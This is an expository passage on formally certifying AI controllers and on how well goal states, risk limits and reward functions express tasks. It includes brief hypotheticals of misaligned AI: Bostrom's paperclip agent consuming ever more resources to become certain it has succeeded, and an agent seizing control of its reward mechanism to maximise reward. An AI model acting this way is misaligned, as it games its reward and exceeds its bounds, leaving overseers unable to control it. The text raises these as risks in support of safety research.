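A certificate is valid only relative to its world model. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

Suppose a certificate limits the risk of harm to 0.001, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. If it does, the certificate no longer limits the risk, which could be as high as 1. The overall bound is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011. Tightening the certificate's limit to one in a billion would only lower the overall bound to about 0.010.

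Small errors in the model also add up. If its probability for any event in the next step is off by at most $10^{-6}$, its risk estimate for a run of 10,000 steps can be off by up to 0.01. Without a deadline, there may be no useful bound on the error, because the agent may keep repeating an action whose small risk the model omits.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond by making the world model cautious. It should cover all future effects that matter for the specification and, where possible, allow for more behaviour than can occur. The verifier can also work with a set or distribution of models, as the robust shields did with interval MDPs. This protects against uncertainty the designers have thought of, such as an interval for the probability of a skid, but not against an unknown forklift.

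Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. A program compares incoming observations with the world model, and a backup controller can take over if they don't match. The certificate would cover the combination of main controller, monitor and backup. Delgrange similarly suggests that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. Both measures work only if the error becomes visible before it does damage. If a forklift comes round the corner at full speed, the monitor has little time to react, so the certificate also needs a bound on how quickly things can go wrong.

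### When the agent cannot see the state

An advanced agent will rarely know the full state of its environment. For example, it may not know whether a message is genuine or what another program is about to do. Its model is then a partially observable MDP, like the hospital robot's model with the faulty lamp.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. It proves the same for avoiding unsafe states, and shows that approximating the best probability is also undecidable.

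The difficulty is easiest to see for a robot that observes nothing, so its plan is a fixed list of actions. A program can try all lists of one action, then all lists of two, and so on, calculating each list's probability of success. It will eventually find a list whose probability exceeds the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it will search forever, and there is no general test for when to stop. If the robot can see the state, a finite search is enough, because one of finitely many memoryless policies is optimal.

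Madani and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that always finds a safe controller when one exists, but not the certification of a particular controller, which is what a verifier is usually given. If the model is finite and the controller has finite memory, combining them gives a process without choices, and the verifier can calculate the probability of harm by solving a system of linear equations.

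The proponents rely on this division of labour. In Ammann's thesis, AI does the difficult search while the checker stays small and trusted. The combined model may still be enormous because it includes everything the controller can remember, so the verifier would again need a certificate instead of a table. If the search fails, it remains unknown whether a safe controller exists.

### Writing down harm

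A designer can define harm in the warehouse as a collision, but there is no obvious list of unsafe states for an agent that sends emails, writes software and spends money. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are not easy to formalise in general, but they point to existing theoretical definitions and to narrower ones for particular applications.

They also suggest using several specifications at once. If a system violates each of three specifications with probability at most 0.001, it violates at least one with probability at most 0.003. This bound does not cover harms that appear in none of the specifications, as in the hospital example, where the isolation rule was missing.

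Designers could also use a probability distribution over specifications to express doubt about which one is right. Suppose they give 90% weight to a specification that the system violates with probability 0.001 and 10% to one that it violates with probability 0.5. The average risk is about 0.051, and nearly all of it comes from the second specification, so the designers need to settle whether that specification is right.

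Ammann's thesis mentions comparing the system with doing nothing. One way to write such a limit is

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\text{harm}) - \Pr{}_{\text{nothing}}(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

If a grid has a 2% chance of a blackout this year without any AI, a controller should not have to meet an absolute risk limit of 0.1% before anyone may use it. With $\delta = 0.001$, the controller may raise the risk to at most 2.1%. The verifier needs two reachability probabilities instead of one. But a controller that prevented every ordinary blackout and caused just as many new ones would also pass, so this limit does little to establish who is responsible.

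As AI takes over more of the proof search, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that show people unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools can show a reviewer a run that satisfies the formula, but the reviewer still has to recognise that something in it is wrong. The programme also funds research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. AI systems may also help write the specifications, and Ammann lists as an open question how far the approach depends on those systems being reliable and aligned.

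### The pursuit of certainty

Even a correctly specified goal may cause trouble if the agent tries to maximise the probability of achieving it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. A rational agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted. So even after making the paperclips, the AI keeps checking, and it may use ever more resources to reduce the remaining doubt.

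The undiscounted objective has this property. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of its count, and each recount finds and corrects half of the remaining errors. The first recount raises its probability of success by 0.005 and the second by 0.0025. Every further recount adds some value without a penalty. The warehouse vehicle that took the outer loop had the same incentive. With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, the agent would stop after three.

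Bostrom's example depends on the agent being unsure whether it has reached the goal. In pass-or-fail training, the run ends when the checker gives its verdict, and no later action can change the reward. But before the verdict, the agent has a reason to raise the probability of acceptance by any available means. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one way to maximise a reward signal is to take control of the mechanism that provides it.

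A designer can instead require a probability of success of at least $p$. Once a plan meets this threshold, the objective gives no reward for more certainty. An agent that has to succeed with probability 0.95 can stop once it is 99% sure of its count. If the agent is also unsure of its world model, it can average the probability of success over the models it considers possible and compare the result with $p$, so this uncertainty does not restart the pursuit of certainty.

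Bostrom anticipates this reply. A threshold allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to, because a plan that uses enormous resources to get close to certainty also meets the threshold. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds might choose that one. The designer therefore has to add a second aim that favours modest plans, as minimising cost did for the warehouse vehicle. The cost has to include everything that matters, since the agent can still use unlimited amounts of any resource the designer left out.

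The threshold must also be achievable. If the best available plan succeeds with probability 0.94 and the designer requires 0.95, an agent that follows the rule of Pan and colleagues will prioritise raising the probability, which makes it a maximiser again. The designer can prevent this by specifying a fallback for that case, such as stopping and asking a person.

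## What goal states cannot express, and what rewards cannot

Battery use in the warehouse and the nuisance of an alert in the cockpit both had to be modelled as numerical costs, because goals and unsafe states could not express them. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) treats it as a standard property that every goal set has a matching reward function. Reward functions can also be converted into goal sets, provided the designer may invent goal states that correspond to nothing in the robot's surroundings. However, a single reward function generally cannot express limits on risk.

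### What a fixed goal set leaves out

Suppose a courier robot delivers parcels in a hospital, and the designer marks every collision as unsafe. One route has a 2% chance of scraping a wall, and another has a 1% chance of hitting a patient. The second route has the lower $W$, so it counts as safer. The designer can give each harm its own unsafe set and its own limit, say 0.05 for scrapes and 0.0001 for injuries. But as long as both limits hold, the objective doesn't favor accepting more scrapes in return for fewer injuries.

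A similar problem arises when success is a matter of degree. If the goal is to deliver all ten parcels, nine deliveries count the same as none. By late afternoon, the robot has delivered five. It can deliver three more for certain, or try a shortcut that lets it deliver the remaining five with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it stuck. The first option gives eight parcels and the second gives 5.5 on average, but only the second has any chance of reaching the goal. If the designer lowers the goal to eight parcels, the robot sensibly takes the certain option, but it has no reason to deliver a ninth parcel on days when it could.

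Investors who aim for a fixed sum behave in the same way. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes people with a given budget and time frame who want to maximise the probability that their final wealth reaches a fixed amount. Their best strategy is essentially all or nothing, because they gain nothing from exceeding the target or from only getting close to it.

A risk limit also rules out a policy that exceeds it only slightly, even if that policy is much more likely to succeed. With $\delta = 0.02$, the designer accepts a policy with a risk of 0.0199 and a 50% chance of success but rejects one with a risk of 0.0201 and a 99% chance, though few people who saw both would choose the first.

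Some of this can be expressed if the state records more information. The table starts with a floor of 40 squares and adds one record to the state at a time.

| Added to the state | Possible values | States in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the robot's square | – | 40 |
| Number of parcels delivered | 11 | 440 |
| Battery charge, in whole percent | 101 | 44,440 |
| Steps left until evening, up to 200 | 201 | 8,932,440 |

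The designer can now define a goal such as "at least eight parcels delivered by evening, with a fifth of the battery left". If the parcels have different addresses, the state must record which ones have been delivered, so the 11 values become 1,024, as with the ten rooms visited in any order. The last total rises to about 830 million. Continuous quantities also need to be rounded to a grid, and the collision-avoidance studies showed how much the choice of grid can change the answer.

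Even with counters, each goal divides outcomes into only two groups. The expected number of parcels delivered is the sum of ten reachability probabilities: the chance of delivering at least one, at least two, and so on up to ten. The designer wants to maximize this sum, but a policy that maximizes one of these probabilities may do poorly on another.

### Risk over an endless run

Counters cannot rescue a risk limit for a task that never ends. Suppose the robot works day and night and has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone at every step, whatever it does. Its chance of causing no injury in a million steps is

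$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37,$$

and over an endless run the chance is 0. So $W = 1$, and no policy can meet any limit below 1. A robot with a risk of one in a hundred per step also has $W = 1$, although it injures someone after 100 steps on average instead of a million. Judged by $W$ alone, the two robots are equally dangerous.

The designer can make the limit meaningful by adding a horizon. A limit of 0.01 allows the first robot to work for about 10,050 steps. But risk after the horizon doesn't count, so the robot may spend its last counted step parking where a bed is about to pass. Requiring it to finish in its dock would prevent this. A moving window, which limits the risk over the next 10,000 steps from any moment to 0.01, has no last step, but the risk over 100 successive windows can still reach 0.63.

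Some tasks end on their own. An aircraft encounter is over when the aircraft have passed, and a delivery is over when the robot arrives. A delivery of 20 steps has a risk of only about 0.00002, but 50,000 deliveries add up to a million steps. As in training, a risk limit for each run does not determine how many runs or robots the designer will allow.

For work with no natural end, a rate is more informative. The first robot causes one injury per million steps and the second causes 10,000. To calculate a rate, the designer has to stop treating the unsafe state as absorbing and model what happens after an injury, because a run that ends at the first injury can't include a second. An average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across steps. A risk of 0.1 at one step in every 100,000, and no risk at the others, gives the same average as a risk of one in a million at every step, so the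 designer may want to limit the risk of each action as well.

Discounted costs appear to avoid the problem, but they have a horizon too, which the designer sets, perhaps without noticing, by choosing $\gamma$. If the first injury ends the run and has a cost of 1, then at $\gamma = 0.99999$ the careful robot has an expected cost of about 0.09 and the careless one about 0.999. This discount acts as the random deadline from the river example, now 100,000 steps away on average.

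### Turning a discounted reward into a goal

The same deadline turns any bounded discounted reward into a reachability problem. The construction scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two absorbing states, "win" and "lose". At every step, the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise continues as in the original model. If it stops in state $s$, it moves to "win" with probability $R(s)$ and to "lose" with probability $1-R(s)$.

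The probability that the run is still going at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$. The chance of winning is therefore

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\text{win}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t)] = (1-\gamma)\,J(\pi),$$

and the policy that is most likely to win is the one with the highest discounted reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a robot that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 50 and a chance of winning of 0.5.

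Because the run may stop at any step, the agent cannot stay among the original states forever. The new model therefore has no end components among those states, and its Bellman equation has only one solution.

A designer can rescale rewards from between −5 and 5 to between 0 and 1 by adding 5 and dividing by 10. Adding 5 raises the value of every policy by the same amount only if the robot keeps collecting the shifted reward after it has finished. A depot where the reward was 0 must therefore give 0.5 at every step after the robot arrives, because if it gave nothing, the robot could gain by never arriving.

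Researchers in planning use related constructions. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) replaces numerical rewards with yes-or-no variables, including one that accumulates over the run, so that a program can plan by statistical inference. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) derives the usual discount factor from an exponentially distributed random horizon. Other distributions give other kinds of discounting, for which there is in general no Bellman equation.

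For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the program can pick one step uniformly at random and let the run win with a probability equal to that step's reward. If the program used the penalties in ACAS X the same way, to decide whether the run loses, an alert would be a hundredth as likely as a near-collision to make the run lose.

The designer does not need the transition probabilities to set up this translation. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation in the opposite direction, from goals to discounted rewards, works for all transition probabilities. The invented goal is also easier to learn. Yang and colleagues showed that goals without a deadline have no general learning guarantee, whereas discounted rewards do. "Eventually win" has no fixed deadline either, but the learner is given the probability $1-\gamma$ that a run stops at each step, so the guarantee for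 discounted rewards also applies to this goal.

None of this makes the translation a good training method. A learner that saw only wins and losses would need about 2,500 runs to estimate a 50% chance of winning with a standard error of 0.01. If the robot earns 0.5 at every step, a learner that saw the rewards could compute its value without any noise. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* adds that when the discount factor is small, the random clock may usually stop before the agent can reach the target, so the agent may be maximising the probability of a rare event.

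The translation shows that probabilities of reaching a goal can rank policies as finely as a discounted reward does. The courier's difficulty therefore came from the designer's insistence that the goal be a real state of the hospital, such as "all ten parcels delivered", which loses that precision.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a random target

Economists found the same equivalence for single decisions. In the theory of expected utility, a person gives each outcome $x$ a number $U(x)$ and chooses the action with the highest average. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, noticed that if $U$ increases from 0 to 1, it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most $x$. They call this random quantity a benchmark. If $T$ is the benchmark and $X$ is the uncertain result of an action,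 then

$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)] = \sum_x \Pr(X = x)\,\Pr(T \le x) = \Pr(X \ge T),$$

as long as $T$ is independent of $X$. Maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of meeting a target that nobody knows exactly.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend this to Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for decisions in which people must supply their own probabilities. They prove that if a person's choices satisfy these axioms, nobody can tell from those choices whether the person is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

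This removes the courier's all-or-nothing behaviour, which came from fixing the target at ten. If the target is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the three certain deliveries, which bring the total to eight, meet it with probability 0.8. The shortcut meets it with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each probability is the expected number of parcels divided by ten.

The distribution of the target also determines how the robot treats risk. Suppose it can deliver five parcels for certain or gamble on an equal chance of ten or none. If the targets from 1 to 10 are equally likely, both options score 0.5. If instead targets 1 to 5 have probability 0.15 each and targets 6 to 10 have 0.05 each, the certain option scores 0.75 and the gamble still scores 0.5. In general, a person who thinks low targets are most likely is averse to risk. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this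 a pessimistic benchmark and compare it to a belief in Murphy's Law, because the person expects the benchmark to turn out badly.

Degrees of harm can be expressed in the same way. The designer can put a probability distribution over the threshold at which damage becomes unsafe, instead of choosing a fixed amount. If the threshold is uniformly distributed between £0 and £10,000, damage of £500 counts as failure with probability 0.05.

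The target can also depend on circumstances. Suppose it snows on half of all days, and the hospital needs eight parcels on an ordinary day but only four in snow. One robot delivers eight on ordinary days and four in snow, so it always meets the target. Another does the reverse and meets it half the time. Both robots deliver four and eight parcels equally often, so a utility that depends only on the number of parcels gives them the same expected value. Bordley and LiCalzi give a similar example with investments and inflation. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) concludes that the target-based approach is more general than expected utility once targets and results may be correlated. In this example, a reward function can match the target-based approach if the state includes the weather.

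Bordley and LiCalzi regard the choice between utilities and targets as a matter of convenience, and they think people often find targets easier to state. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the random target and admit that they find none completely convincing. The most useful one for safety is a threshold of ruin that the decision-maker knows only imperfectly.

### A penalty that works like a switch

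The comparison looks different when the designer wants to limit a probability. At the river, suppose the robot receives 1 at the depot and loses $\lambda$ in the water, without discounting. Its options are worth

- bridge: $0.96 - 0.04\lambda$
- ice: $0.90 - 0.10\lambda$
- staying at A: 0

The ice is worse than the bridge for every penalty. The bridge is better than staying if $\lambda$ is below 24 and worse if it is above 24. With a risk limit of 0.02, the best policy was to flip a coin once and take the bridge on heads. This policy is worth $0.48 - 0.02\lambda$, which is halfway between the value of staying, 0, and the value of always taking the bridge. It is therefore among the best policies only at $\lambda = 24$, where staying, always taking the bridge and every mixture of the two tie, just as the warehouse routes tie at a price of 75.

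Tuning the penalty therefore cannot produce the coin policy. At a penalty of 23.9 the robot always crosses, with twice the permitted risk, and at 24.1 it never moves. An ordinary reward is enough with the risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because the restricted actions enforce the limit.

Sometimes a penalty matches a limit. If every crossing ends either at the depot or in the water, a penalty of 19 makes the robot cross exactly when the risk is below 0.05, since $(1 - r) - 19r$ is positive only for $r < 0.05$. But suppose that on another river a crossing succeeds with probability 0.5, ends in the water with probability 0.04, and otherwise leaves the robot stranded but dry. The risk is within the limit, yet crossing is worth 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26, so the robot stays. A penalty below 12.5 would make it cross, but would also make it cross the first kind of river at a risk of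 0.06. The designer could restore the limit of 0.05 by rewarding being stranded as much as arriving, but then the reward would no longer favor arriving over being stranded.

Littman and colleagues drew attention to this dependence in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017). They wanted task descriptions that keep their meaning when the environment changes, and they doubted that designers could choose sensible penalties for minor mishaps such as scuffing a wall. "Reach the depot and keep the risk below 0.05" means the same at every river, whereas the effect of a penalty of 19 depends on how the crossings can end. Their language is a variant of linear temporal logic in which a requirement such as "eventually" can expire at a random time. This makes approximate learning possible in finite time, but it also gives slow successes less weight, as discounting did for the slow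 path at the river.

Including success in a combined reward also makes the value harder to interpret after training, as *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* argues. With a penalty of 19, the bridge has a value of 0.20. A policy that reaches the goal in 20% of runs and otherwise stays on the bank has the same value, although it never puts the robot in the water.

Summing the rewards for separate requirements can also change the task. Suppose a robot must collect both a sample and a form. One plan always gets exactly one of them, and another gets both with probability 0.45 and otherwise neither. With a reward of 1 for each item, the first plan has an expected total of 1 and the second 0.9, but only the second can complete the task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the related point that combining the best behaviours for two goals need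 not give the best behaviour for the combined goal. In temporal logic, the designer joins the two requirements with "and", and the product automaton supplies the memory needed to track them.

### Tasks that no single reward captures

Choosing better penalties cannot always remove these difficulties. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a task as a ranking of all policies and ask when a single reward function that depends only on the current state and action gives the same ranking. For a task that combines several discounted rewards, they prove that this is possible only when the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards.

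One of their examples is to maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. No single reward function ranks policies this way, except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets or that none exceeds. In the river example, let $x$ be the probability that a mixed policy ever takes the bridge, and let the risk limit be 0.02. As $x$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the policy improves because it succeeds more often while staying within the limit. Just above 0.5, it breaks the limit and ranks below every policy that meets it. Under a single reward function, the policy's value changes along a straight line as $x$ rises, so it cannot go up and then drop.

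Skalse and Abate note that any given deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal under some reward. They still require a reward to capture the whole ranking of policies, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. This reason is strong in robotics but weaker for the river, where a program can calculate the optimal policy.

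Skalse and Abate's second result concerns caution about money or other totals. Many people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million or nothing, and economists model this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, no second reward function can have a total equal to such a utility of the first function's total on every possible run, because the value of the next $1,000 depends on how much the agent already has, which the current state may not include. A second reward function can preserve the order of the runs only by multiplying the original total by a positive number and adding a constant.

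The exception they describe is a tree-shaped model, where each state can have only one past. The state then determines the total so far, and other transformations become possible. Adding a running total to the state has much the same effect, but it increases the number of states, as the counters for parcels and battery charge do.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that rewards cannot capture some even simpler tasks. In one, an agent moves between two states with two actions in each, and it must choose different actions in the two states. The acceptable policies are action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. No reward can therefore make only the two acceptable policies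 optimal.

For a similar reason, neither rewards nor fixed goal states can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state records only the agent's position. The agent may choose any of the four directions but must then keep to it, and its position isn't enough to tell which one it chose. If the state also records the first direction, both methods work, because the designer can penalize any change of direction or mark it as unsafe.

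Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. For a given task and environment, a linear program can find a matching reward function, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. It does this by comparing the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action.

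Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, even when the environments share the same states and actions. The designer therefore needs to know where the agent will operate, a requirement Littman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, the designer can work out the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. No single reward does this in every environment, unless the requirement makes no real difference. Linear temporal logic cannot express the instruction either, because it describes only what happens on a run. PCTL can, because its probability formulas can be nested, as in the question about silent collision warnings.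 The calculation requires solving two reachability problems. The first finds the states from which the agent can return with certainty, and the second treats all the others as unsafe.

This kind of requirement can protect against errors in a simulator. If the simulator underestimates the wind, an agent that only has to avoid the cliff may walk along its edge. Requiring it to avoid places from which it could quickly fall keeps it farther away. At the river, however, the robot has no way back across the bridge, so requiring it to always be able to return to A would keep it from delivering anything.

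### What the reward hypothesis requires

Many reinforcement learning researchers think rewards are enough to express any goal. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the exact conditions for this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They consider preferences between probability distributions over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

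Four of the axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though the person may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

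The fifth axiom concerns time. If the same step $t$ comes before two histories, the strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and this factor may depend only on the step. The utility of a history then has the form

$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Reaching a goal before an unsafe state fits this form. A step that enters a goal has $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, a step that enters an unsafe state has $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, and every other step has $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. Maximising the reach-avoid probability is therefore compatible with the reward hypothesis, as long as the discount may vary from step to step.

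Bowling and colleagues also compare policies in a way that takes delay into account. They prefer a policy that is ahead of another at every horizon from some point on. At every horizon of two or more steps, a robot that takes the bridge at once is ahead of one that first waits a step, so they prefer its policy even though both robots eventually succeed with probability 0.96.

A risk limit breaks two of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small constrained MDP, and the river example shows it too. With a limit of 0.02, staying at A ranks above the bridge, because the bridge has a risk of 0.04. If each option is mixed equally with staying, the first mixture is still staying, and the second is the coin policy, which meets the limit and succeeds with probability 0.48. The second mixture therefore ranks above the first, which reverses the original preference and violates independence.

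Continuity fails when the coin policy ranks first, staying second and the bridge last. It requires some mixture of the coin policy and the bridge to rank equal to staying. But any mixture that includes the bridge has a risk above 0.02, so it ranks below staying, and the coin policy alone ranks above staying.

A defender of the hypothesis can take this as a criticism of risk limits. The designer approves of tossing the coin, but if it comes up heads and the designer applies the limit again, the robot faces a risk of 0.04 and has to stay. A preference that changes like this, although nothing unexpected has happened, is an odd basis for a decision. The designer could instead state how much success is worth relative to harm.

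That reply is persuasive for one person with one set of preferences, but less so for a regulator, who may set a limit because the people at risk and the people who benefit disagree about how much benefit would justify the risk. The regulator can also check a limit without knowing what the operator hopes to gain, but still has to choose whether the limit applies at the start or in every state.

Risk-sensitive tasks raise a different problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. The goal is a high average total with low variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if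 it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by enlarging the state. A reward can then make the second policy optimal, but it still cannot rank all policies by average and variance, because variance depends on how runs differ from one another and cannot be computed by scoring each run separately and averaging the scores.

They also answer the two-state example of Abel and colleagues. Wanting different actions in the two states violates the fifth axiom, because the better action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. Later work by Abel and others removes the conflict by including the earlier action in the state.

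Other critics question the axioms themselves. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. A hospital, for example, may have no way to decide how much of its patients' privacy to trade for their safety. The designer could instead set a separate limit on the probability of violating each, though this works only if some policy meets both limits.

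*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives regulating body temperature and blood sugar work more as minimum requirements than as quantities to maximise, because both variables have lethal limits. Its example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, which is a constrained MDP. An animal that maximised its lifetime food intake would also avoid danger, since it cannot eat after it dies, so the example is not decisive. But that animal's caution would depend on how much food it could still expect to eat, and in a poor season it would accept risks that a fixed budget forbids.

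Abel and Ho separate the notation of a goal from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all behaviour in the same way. On this view, goal states, penalties and formulas are different notations, and the useful questions are which rankings each can express and how easily people and algorithms can work with it. Abel and Ho expect more such results. They point to recent work on agents whose state includes the total they have accumulated so far. Such an agent can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a given range, which a reward based only on its latest experience could not express.
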